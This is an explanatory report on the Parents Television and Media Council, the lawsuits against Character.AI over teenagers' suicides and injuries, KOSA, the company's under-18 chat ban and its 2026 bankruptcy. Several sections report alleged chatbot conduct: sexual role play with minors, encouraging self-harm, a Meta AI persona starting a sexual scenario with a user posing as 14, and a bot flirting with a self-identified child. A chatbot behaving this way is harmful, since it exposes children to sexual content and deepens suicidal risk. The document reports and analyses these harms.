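# The Parents Television and Media Council on Character.AI and AI companion apps for children

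## The council, Character.AI and the lawsuits

The Parents Television and Media Council was an American advocacy group that campaigned for thirty years against sex, violence and profanity in entertainment. Character.AI is an online platform where people create and talk to chatbots with set personalities. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. The council turned to children and AI chatbots in 2025, while several families were suing Character Technologies over the deaths and injuries of their children. The council was not a party to any of the suits. It filed for liquidation on 3 October 2025, 26 days before Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its chatbots for users under 18. Character Technologies settled the main lawsuits in January 2026. Nine months later, CBS News'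 *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy.

### The council's methods

L. Brent Bozell III, a conservative activist, founded the group in 1995 as the Parents Television Council. It began as the Hollywood arm of his Media Research Center, which monitored the entertainment industry for liberal bias. Council analysts watched prime-time television, counted what they objected to and published the results. They gave each programme separate traffic-light ratings for sex, violence and profanity, and an overall rating: green for all ages, yellow for unsuitable for children under 14, and red for adults only. In a 2010 report, they counted 111 instances of profanity in the 8 p.m. hour, up from ten in 2005.

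The council's ratings were advice to parents. To put pressure on the networks, it relied on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters and takes complaints about indecency. The council organised its members to complain in bulk, and in 2004 the commission reported that the group was the source of most of the content complaints it received. Members also wrote to the sponsors of programmes the council disliked, backed by the threat of a boycott. *Conservative TV watchdog Parents Television Council declares bankruptcy* reports an estimate by Tim Winter, a former president of the group, that it had redirected "tens of millions of dollars" towards family-friendly shows. Throughout the council's existence, critics accused it of promoting censorship.

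Complaints to the FCC only work against broadcasters. As James points out, the commission does not regulate streaming services, YouTube or TikTok, where much of the audience went. On 14 April 2021 the council added "and Media" to its name to signal that it meant to cover every entertainment platform. It had some success outside broadcasting. Netflix cut a scene from *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a girl's suicide, after the council and other organisations objected.

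### How Character.AI works

A companion chatbot simulates a personal relationship, such as that of a friend, partner or confidant, whether it was built for that purpose or its users use it that way. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a separate organisation that advises parents on technology, told Greenfield (2024), in *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges*, that a bank's service chatbot responds to requests, while a companion tries to form or simulate a relationship with the user. According to the Common Sense Media guide, companions typically remember personal details from earlier conversations, play the part of mentors and friends, and agree with the user more readily than ordinary chatbots do.

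Character.AI users pick one of millions of characters or make a new one. Users created almost all of the characters, a company spokesperson said in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). Making one takes a name, a description and a definition, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), whose account of the app follows the complaint in the first lawsuit. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which the characters respond to. The chat looks like an ordinary messaging app, including the dots that appear while the other side is "typing". Much of it is role play, in which user and character write a scene together, speaking their lines and describing their actions. The basic service was free, and $9.99 a month bought faster replies and some exclusive content.

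Before Character.AI banned chat for users under 18, its minimum age in the United States was 13. Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ in 2023, so a 12-year-old could download it without a parent's approval. Apple had raised its rating to at least 17+ by September 2025, while Google's store listed the app as "Teen".

The council's way of working is poorly suited to chatbots. A television episode is the same for every viewer, so an analyst can watch it once, count the profanities and tell parents what it contains. A chatbot writes each reply in response to what a particular child has typed, and nobody else sees it unless they look at the account. Two children can have very different conversations with the same character, so an age rating for the whole app gives parents little idea of what either child will read.

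Authorship is also less clear on Character.AI than on television, where a network is responsible for what it broadcasts. Character.AI could point out that its users made the characters, but the families' lawyers argued that the company's model largely determines how a character behaves, whoever wrote the description.

### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The account of his use comes from his mother, Megan Garcia. The court accepted it as true for the purpose of an early ruling, but it was never tested at trial.

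In this account he talked to several characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT (cognitive behavioural therapy) therapist", but mostly to ones based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the exchanges were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. Garcia alleged that he was addicted to the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left a school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media. In an interview that Greenfield quotes, Garcia said she had once asked him who he was talking to and was relieved when he answered that it was just an AI bot. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after ten months on the app.

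Garcia sued in the federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her lawyers were the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024), a law firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group. Their complaint combined several kinds of claim:

- strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness or ill intent;
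- negligence, and negligence *per se*, which rests on the breach of a statute (here a Florida law against simulated sexual activity online before children under 16);
- wrongful death and loss of her relationship with her son;
- deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Besides damages, Garcia wanted the court to order filters for harmful content, limits on the use of minors' data in training, and a warning to parents that the app was unsuitable for children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*. The case against Google was based on the technology's origins. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA, which Google refused to release. Google later supplied their company with computing power, and in August 2024 it rehired both men as part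 of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Google denied making or distributing Character.AI.

Character Technologies publicly offered its condolences and said that it took safety very seriously. It asked the judge to dismiss the case. The company mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which courts have protected. It also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a legal duty towards him.

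Judge Anne Conway heard the motions on 28 April 2025 and on 20 May let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' free speech rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She thought the defendants had drawn analogies with other media without explaining why a language model's output was expressive in the same way. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions about content to an AI tool.

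Garcia later told a Senate subcommittee that the court had "so far rejected" the free speech defence (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). This slightly overstates the ruling, which left the question open. Free speech advocates still disliked the ruling, and the campaign group FIRE calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

The ruling on product liability distinguished the app's content from its design. American courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products, and Conway cited earlier cases in which families had failed with such claims over video games and films. But Garcia had also complained about the app's design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude or report indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar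 as the claims arose from such design defects rather than from the ideas or expressions in the app. The council's complaints about television were nearly all about content, which this reasoning leaves outside product liability.

Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Google remained a defendant over allegations that it had made a component of the app and acted as an accomplice. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct had not been directed at Garcia herself. Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case, and the founders could renew their objection to the Florida court's jurisdiction after 90 days.

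On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. So the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. The ruling came closest to addressing causation on the claim that the company failed to warn parents. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the dangers, and Conway held that this was enough to plead the claim, though Garcia would still have had to prove it.

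### The Texas and Colorado suits

The same lawyers filed a second suit in Texas on 9 December 2024, for the parents of two more children. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR report on the case, one was a girl who first used the app at nine and, her parents alleged, saw "hypersexualized content" there. The parents of the other, a 17-year-old boy, alleged that a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. The company would not comment on the suit but said it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive or suggestive content less likely. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that one child's claims returned to court from arbitration in October 2025, after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not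 cover them.

Three more suits were filed on 16 September 2025, the day Garcia testified in the Senate. The best known is over the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado. She died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after she began talking to a character called Hero. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, learned of the conversations only in 2025. They alleged that the app drew her away from her family and friends, that characters engaged her in sexual conversations, and that the company did nothing when she spoke of suicide.

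The Washington Post viewed 300 pages of the chats, which provide some evidence beyond the complaint. Hero told Juliana to talk to people in her life about her feelings and advised her to keep an appointment with a therapist, but its tone stayed cheerful as her messages grew darker. Montoya said her daughter needed a human being to know and needed immediate hospital care, but got a pep talk. Character.AI had no pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline until about October 2024, roughly two years after its launch, and it announced that feature the day after Garcia sued. The transcripts are good evidence of what the app failed to do. Juliana's mother believes her daughter would have lived without the app, but neither that belief nor the transcripts can settle the question. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*, the company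 offered its sympathies and said it invested "tremendous resources" in safety.

The other two suits filed that day bear on what parents can do by themselves. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) says that in one, a Colorado couple had used Google's parental controls to block internet and app access on their daughter's phone and had vetted every app she asked for, but discovered in August 2025 that she was using Character.AI. In the other, a mother in New York State blocked the app after reading about Sewell Setzer. Her daughter then attempted suicide and survived. These accounts, too, are the families' allegations.

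### The settlements

On 6 January 2026 the parties in Texas told the court they had reached a settlement that would probably also resolve the similar cases (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026). A filing in Garcia's case followed the next day. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, counted five settled cases: Garcia's and four in Texas, Colorado and New York. The company, its founders and Google settled with Garcia. They did not disclose the terms, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked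 to teen suicide* (2026). By November Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, described the suits as settled.

None of the five cases reached trial, and no reported ruling in them decides whether a chatbot caused a child's death or injury. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) expects later suits to return to that question, which is hard to answer in any single case because many factors influence a suicide. Whether chatbots are products is also still disputed. Calvert thinks the free speech question may matter most. If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, as Calvert believes, most claims like Garcia's, including those for negligence, would probably fail unless the families could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

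## What the council said about AI chatbots and what it asked for

The council discussed AI chatbots in at least three press releases between May and September 2025. All three are short and consist mostly of quotations from the council's vice president, Melissa Henson.

### The 2025 statements

The first, the Parents Television and Media Council's *PTC Warns New Meta AI Chatbot Can Engage Kids in Sexually Explicit Conversations* (2025), came out on 6 May. Henson warned parents that Meta's chatbot could have sexually explicit conversations with their children, which she called "grooming". The evidence came from the Wall Street Journal, which had tested Meta's chatbots over several months with users of different ages. The Journal found that the official assistant, Meta AI, and many user-made chatbots would join in sexual conversations and sometimes escalate them, even with underage users. In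 one test, Meta AI used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena to begin a graphic sexual scenario with a user who had identified as a 14-year-old girl. Henson asked Meta to halt the chatbot until the company had added "appropriate safeguards". She also asked Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a proposed federal law that would make online platforms responsible for reducing certain harms to minors.

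Senators reintroduced KOSA eight days later. In the council's *PTC Commends Senate Reintroduction of Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), Henson gave two reasons to pass the bill: Meta's chatbot, and adults who had paid teenagers to strip on TikTok's live video service.

The third statement, the council's *PTC Urges Congressional Action on Artificial Intelligence Harms to Children* (2025), followed on 3 September and went further. The council now wanted "stringent safeguards" on every AI product that children can use, and again urged Congress to pass KOSA. It cited four recent news stories:

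- Instagram's chatbot could help teenagers plan suicide;
- Meta's chatbot could have "sensual" chats with children;
- X had released a "spicy" chatbot that offered erotica to users as young as 12;
- a lawsuit accused OpenAI's ChatGPT of encouraging a teenage boy's suicide.

It added that 44 attorneys general had put AI companies on notice the week before.

The council appears never to have commented publicly on Character.AI or the Setzer case, or proposed a minimum age for chatbots. By September 2025, Garcia's lawsuit was more than ten months old and other groups were asking for an age limit of 18. The council came closest when it quoted a passage from the Journal about user-made chatbots on Meta's platforms.

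The council also did not explain what it meant by a safeguard. It did not mention age checks, limits on sexual role play, referrals to a suicide helpline or independent testing before release. Its television ratings had been much more specific and were based on its own analysts' viewing, whereas the 2025 statements relied entirely on other people's findings. Relying on the Journal does not make the warning about Meta wrong. The council had cut its staff by 38% in 2009 and 2010, so it may not have had the people to test chatbots itself.

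### The case for making companies responsible

The three statements and the council's earlier ones on KOSA together contain most of an argument that Congress should require platforms to protect children. In September 2025, Henson said the industry was "just as capable of building technology to protect lives" as it was of building technology that changes them. In *Victory for Children! U.S. Senate Passes Online Child Protection Bill* (2024), she said platforms had seen children as an audience to profit from. In *PTC Calls on U.S. House to Prioritize Online Child Safety*, another statement on the 2024 bill, she said children came to harm because platforms "are not required to protect children".

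The argument is strongest with two more steps, which are a reconstruction. One concerns incentives. Safeguards cost money and may make a product less engaging, while the child's family bears the consequences of an injury. A company that delays a release to add safeguards can lose users to a competitor that doesn't wait, so even well-meaning managers have a reason to release early.

The other step in the argument is that parents cannot fill the gap because they do not see the conversations. Two weeks after the council's September statement, a mother testified to the Senate that Character.AI's chatbots had exposed her son to sexual exploitation and emotional abuse for months (Doe, 2025). She said this happened even though the family used parental controls, limited his screen time and kept him off social media, and that she discovered it only after taking his phone to look for an explanation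 of his behaviour. Her account, like the other families', is an allegation.

The claim that companies can build safeguards is partly right. Character.AI announced its suicide helpline pop-up the day after Garcia sued, so at least some protections were easy to add. Keeping sexual role play away from children is harder, because a company has to know which users are children and its model has to keep refusing through long conversations. The council did not discuss these difficulties.

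The claim about incentives was also weaker in September 2025 than it had been a year earlier. Judge Conway had let Garcia's negligence and product liability claims go ahead in May, and the council cited the suit against OpenAI, so companies had some reason to expect they might have to pay. But a family can sue only after an injury, and the January 2026 settlements left no ruling on what duty a chatbot company owes a child, which a statute could set out in advance.

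### What KOSA would require

Lawmakers introduced the first versions of KOSA in the 2021–22 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The Senate passed one in July 2024, but it stalled in the House. The council supported that bill because of sexual predators, pornography and algorithms that showed teenagers content about eating disorders. In 2025 it added chatbots to its reasons for wanting the law.

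The central provision of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The version senators introduced in 2025 would require a platform to use reasonable care in creating any "design feature", meaning one that encourages minors to use the platform more. The duty covers harms including suicidal behaviour, eating disorders, compulsive use, sexual exploitation, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive use. It applies only if a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it.

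Platforms would also have to:

- give users they know to be under 17 ways to limit who can contact them, curb features such as autoplay and notifications, and opt out of personalised recommendations, with the most protective settings as the default;
- let parents view account settings, restrict purchases, and see and limit the time their child spends on the platform;
- respond to reports of harm within 10 days, or 21 days for platforms with fewer than 10 million monthly users in the United States.

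Under these provisions, parents would learn how long a child had spent on the platform, but platforms would not have to disclose the child's messages. If the problem with chatbots is that parents cannot see the conversations, the parental tools do little to solve it, and any real protection would have to come from the duty of care.

### Whether KOSA would cover Character.AI

It is uncertain whether any of this would apply to Character.AI. The 2025 text covers online platforms, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors use or are likely to use. An online platform must be one that "predominantly provides a community forum for user generated content". A site does not qualify just because it has a chat function incidental to its main purpose.

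Character.AI has some features of such a forum, since users make almost all of the characters and share them. But people mainly use it to talk privately with a model, which writes the replies. Each side's position in the lawsuits would work against that side here. Character Technologies' point that users created the characters would help bring the company under KOSA, while the families' point that the model largely determines how a character behaves would help keep it out. Character.AI might also count as a messaging application. The bill's list of definitions does not include that term, which ordinarily means an app people use to write to each other.

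The same problem affects the council's examples. KOSA plainly covers the social networks run by Instagram, Meta and X, at least where the chatbot is part of the network. ChatGPT is much harder to describe as a community forum, so the law the council asked for might not cover it, even though the ChatGPT suit was the only one of the council's four examples that involved a death.

Senators have since proposed separate rules for chatbots. A draft AI law by Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, combines provisions from KOSA with a separate duty of care for chatbot developers, according to ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026), which opposes the draft. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and the CHATBOT Act as separate bills. The CHATBOT Act would require AI companies to get a parent's consent before a teenager could open an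 account and to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts, according to the chairman, Ted Cruz, in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. There would be less need for a second set of duties if KOSA clearly covered chatbots, though senators may simply want to remove any doubt.

### Where the bill stands

The House and Senate disagree about the duty of care. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package with its own section on children's online safety, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That section has no duty of care and would require "reasonable" policies against a shorter list of harms, which leaves out suicidal behaviour, eating disorders and depression. Two of the council's four examples concerned suicide. Another part of the package includes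 parental controls for AI chatbots.

In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, told critics that the law would be "a floor, not the ceiling", and that states could still pass their own duty-of-care laws.

The Senate committee's version keeps the duty of care and had 75 cosponsors in August. On 17 November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation with the annual defence policy bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027. KOSA was not yet law then. If it does not pass by the end of this Congress, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

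### The censorship charge

Critics have accused KOSA, like the council, of censorship. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Inserra objected that it would let the government define lawful content as dangerous to minors and make platforms prevent harm from it. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the House bill on privacy grounds. Mullin argued that platforms liable for what happens to users they should have known were minors will want to check everyone's age, probably with identity documents or face scans. Both bills specify that they do not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some operators might adopt it anyway to be sure of complying.

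In the council's *Big Tech Needs Accountability, Not Protection, for Keeping Kids Safe Online* (2024), Henson denied that KOSA would censor speech and quoted the bill's Democratic co-author, Senator Richard Blumenthal, as saying, "It's about product design." Two weeks later, in *PTC Says Congress Must Resist Big Tech Fearmongering on Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), she blamed the opposition on lobbyists. That statement cited a New York Post report that five social media companies spent $30 million in 2023 lobbying on KOSA and other technology bills.

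The lobbying figure shows that the companies cared about the outcome, but it has no bearing on whether the constitutional objection is sound. Blumenthal's reply is better, and the 2025 text gives it some support. Its duty of care applies to features that increase use, platforms would not have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something, and officials could not enforce the duty based on users' viewpoints.

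With chatbots, though, design is hard to separate from speech. The council's complaint about Meta concerned the words the chatbot produced, and Meta could only fix that by changing what its model writes. Judge Conway left open whether a model's output counts as protected speech. The council's direct requests to companies avoid this problem because the First Amendment restricts the government. Meta was free to halt or limit its own chatbot at an advocacy group's request.

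### The wrestling settlement

The council's record is another reason to check its facts. Around 2000 it campaigned against *SmackDown!*, a televised wrestling show. The council and Bozell linked the show to the deaths of four children and claimed that several advertisers had abandoned it. The producer, now called World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE), sued. In July 2002 the council, Bozell, the Media Research Center and others settled for $3.5 million, and Bozell published a letter of apology. *Former WWE Foe the PTC Files Bankruptcy* (Johnson, 2025) reprints the letter in full.

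Bozell withdrew the claim that WWE was to blame for any of the deaths. The main case was the death of Tiffany Eunick, whom another child, Lionel Tate, had killed in Florida. Tate had been watching *The Flintstones* and another cartoon, but a source had told the campaigners that he was watching a WWE programme at the time and used a wrestling move on her. Bozell also retracted the claims about advertisers, many of which had never advertised on the show. He did not withdraw the council's objections to the content of WWE's programmes, but he wrote that WWE had changed its standards and the council was now much less concerned.

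Bozell said the false statements had been based on "media reports and source information", and the 2025 statements on chatbots had much the same basis. Some of the false information about the Tate case came from people close to it, and the claim about ChatGPT came from one side of a lawsuit. The council was more careful this time, writing that the chatbot had "allegedly" encouraged the suicide. The Journal's tests are a different kind of evidence, because they recorded what Meta's chatbots wrote and don't depend on any theory of why a child died. The settlement is therefore a good reason to be wary when the council blames a product for a death, but it hardly affects the warning about Meta. Bozell had also left the council in 2006, long before it took up AI.

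### The end of the council

The council filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware on 3 October 2025, a month after its last statement on AI. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells an organisation's assets to pay its creditors. Chapter 11 would have let the council keep operating while it reorganised. It had assets of $91,873.93 and debts of $284,823.58, according to RBR's *‘Protecting Children’ From Digital, TV Dangers Won’t Continue For Parents Council*. The debts included staff salaries, insurance payments and credit card bills.

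Donations had fallen by about two thirds, from $4.7 million in 2007 to $1.6 million in 2023. "Like most businesses, it came down to money," Tim Winter told James. James also pointed to the audience's move to streaming and to settings that now let parents block programmes.

A week after the filing, the council's website still had no notice of the closure, and an automatic reply from its president, Jon Yasuda, said he no longer worked there. The Media Research Center was not part of the bankruptcy. The council's programme ratings, complaint campaigns and lobbying for KOSA ended, and Winter said other organisations would have to take over its mission. Thomas (2025) reported in *Parent Television Council, Who Criticized WWE In 2000s, Files For Bankruptcy* that the court had notified 26 creditors and scheduled their meeting for 5 November.

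## Character.AI's ban on under-18 chat and how it was received

Character.AI restricted minors' use of its chatbots in stages, adding safety features in late 2024 and announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat. The council had already filed for liquidation, so the praise and criticism of the ban came from others.

### Changes before the ban

By December 2024 the company had added its suicide helpline pop-up and a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. Users aged 16 to 18 also had fewer chat styles to choose from, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the platform.

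The teenage settings only worked if teenagers gave their real age. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns that users enter their own date of birth, which nobody verifies, and can easily give a false one. The guide appears to predate the end of under-18 chat.

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced AI-generated video feeds and storytelling features under Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025. It therefore still had features to offer teenagers when it removed their access to chat.

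### How the ban worked

Character.AI planned to phase out chat for under-18s over 27 days. It would first limit them to two hours a day, then lower the limit until chat ended by 25 November, Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The separate teenage version of chat would also end, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025).

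To enforce the ban, the company introduced a new system of age assurance, the general term for estimating or verifying a user's age. It had three layers:

- the company's own model, which estimates a user's age from their interactions on the platform and other data;
- outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, which Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* says the company would combine with its own model;
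- facial recognition or a government identity document where the other methods were not enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

If a system like this mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult may have to show their face or an identity document to keep chatting. If it mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets the adult version without the protections of the old teenage model. Making the system stricter catches more minors but also stops more adults.

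The company also said it would set up an independent AI safety lab, as *Inside Character AI and OpenAI's policy changes* noted.

### Why the company acted

In a statement quoted by Movieguide, a film review site, Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in AI chats. It said it did not take the ban "lightly".

The questions from regulators included an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, into how chatbots affected children. The inquiry covered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In Congress, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in the week of the announcement.

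Nolan lists several news reports about characters that users had made. In 2024 the BBC found chatbots impersonating two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey, who was murdered, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide. Fortune found others based on Sewell Setzer. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI removed several of the chatbots the bureau had flagged, but users have made millions of characters, and removing bad ones one at a time is slow. Ending chat for minors does not require the company to find every bad character first.

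Character.AI described its measures as "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). Meta's plans support this comparison, since its controls would let parents block AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed, but a child could keep chatting unless a parent stepped in.

### Reactions to the announcement

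The families' lawyers differed in how much credit they gave the company. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, was suing Character.AI at the time, but said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. He called the ban "a step in the right direction" and hoped other companies would follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). He added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done.

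Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. She also said it had not addressed the possible psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. The gradual reduction in hours partly addressed this last concern, though less than four weeks is a short time to replace something a teenager has relied on for months.

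Jain objected more broadly that the ban did not change the product's design. She argued that the features that make users dependent also affect adults, and that the company still had the same incentives to build them. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern harm to adults. She describes the ban's limits fairly, but they are not a reason to think it would fail to protect children, since a child who cannot use the chatbot is not exposed to its design. Her objection matters for children mainly if the age checks are weak, because children who get past them are using a product designed for adults.

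Megan Garcia focused on those checks, saying the company's solution was "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Jain also thought the product should have had age limits when it was released, and said the ban followed the industry's usual pattern of launching first and making small changes after people have been hurt.

The technology industry was more positive. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a trade association, compared the ban to the age ratings that film and video-game companies adopted voluntarily. She said the First Amendment encourages companies to make this kind of choice about whom they speak to. Like the council's direct requests to companies, the ban avoids the constitutional dispute over KOSA. The comparison with ratings is inexact because a film rating often leaves the decision to a parent, whereas Character.AI's ban applied even to teenagers whose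 parents were happy for them to chat.

### Teenage users

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how teenagers react to losing a chatbot. The researchers collected posts from 260 Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out those probably written by people aged 13 to 17. Their final set had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts about companion chatbots, not only Character.AI.

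The posts described comfort and a place to rehearse relationships, but also emotional dependence and trouble at school and with friends. Platform changes and service interruptions could be distressing, and knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent grief or guilt. This gives some support to Jain's worry about cutting teenagers off, but it also supports keeping them from becoming attached in the first place.

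The study cannot show how common such reactions are, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words suggesting attachment, distress and overuse. Teenagers who used a chatbot casually and gave it up without trouble are likely to be missing. The researchers also did not verify anyone's age. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found.

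### Whether the ban worked

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the ban, such as trying to open accounts as a minor and counting how many get through, so the available evidence is indirect.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's enforcement of age limits as weak, because it is easy to sign up with a false age. The study adds that young people "anecdotally" still get access, citing the characters and funny conversations they share on TikTok. This is thin evidence about the ban. The study refers to 25 November 2025 as a future date, so at least part of the description seems to predate the new age checks. A TikTok clip also doesn't show when the conversation took place or how old the user was.

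*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) is a more careful study, but it tested other chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five had rules restricting use by children under 13. Researchers posed as users of different ages in 1,050 experiments. When a simulated child stated an age or school grade, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When they had only indirect clues, such as homework questions or favourite programmes, they were correct 19% of the time at first and 42% later in the conversation. None blocked the simulated children they had identified.

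These results suggest that a company can often recognise a child who mentions their age, if it chooses to use that information. The simulated children were between 5 and 11. Character.AI has the harder task of telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, who may write in much the same way, though it has more to go on than a single short conversation. The company has not disclosed how its age estimation works, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate it is.

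In November 2026, a year after the ban took effect, more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's roughly 21 million US accounts were registered to minors, according to a figure from the company's bankruptcy case. The company knows these users' ages, so it can easily keep them out of open-ended chat. They may be using stories and videos, or may have stopped using the app. The number of minors registered with adult birth dates would show whether the ban works, but it is unknown.

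The ban may even have increased that number by giving teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age. Those who gave their real age used to get a restricted chatbot, but after the ban they got none. This protects honest teenagers more fully than the old settings did, but whether children are safer overall depends on how many of those who lie the age checks catch.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" over the past year and said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer.

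That explanation is too general to show how much the ban contributed. The ban probably reduced use and subscriptions somewhat, but the company had also faced the families' lawsuits and state investigations. It had continued to add safety measures in 2026, including closer monitoring of conversations and help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

As part of the sale, Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The licence is non-exclusive, so whoever bought the platform could keep using the same technology. Disney also said it would hire most of the staff, according to Harrison Dupré.

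On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated a day earlier, as the opening bidder for the platform itself. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret because disclosure could reveal its investment strategy, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

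Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), whose title refers to the part of the bankruptcy code that governs such sales. News reports gave different prices because they were counting different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The opening bid from Smirks and Pangs, in cash, with certain liabilities on top |
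| $24.7 million | The cash part of its winning bid |
| Over $32 million | Its whole winning bid, including non-cash consideration |
| $20 million | Disney's separate licence |

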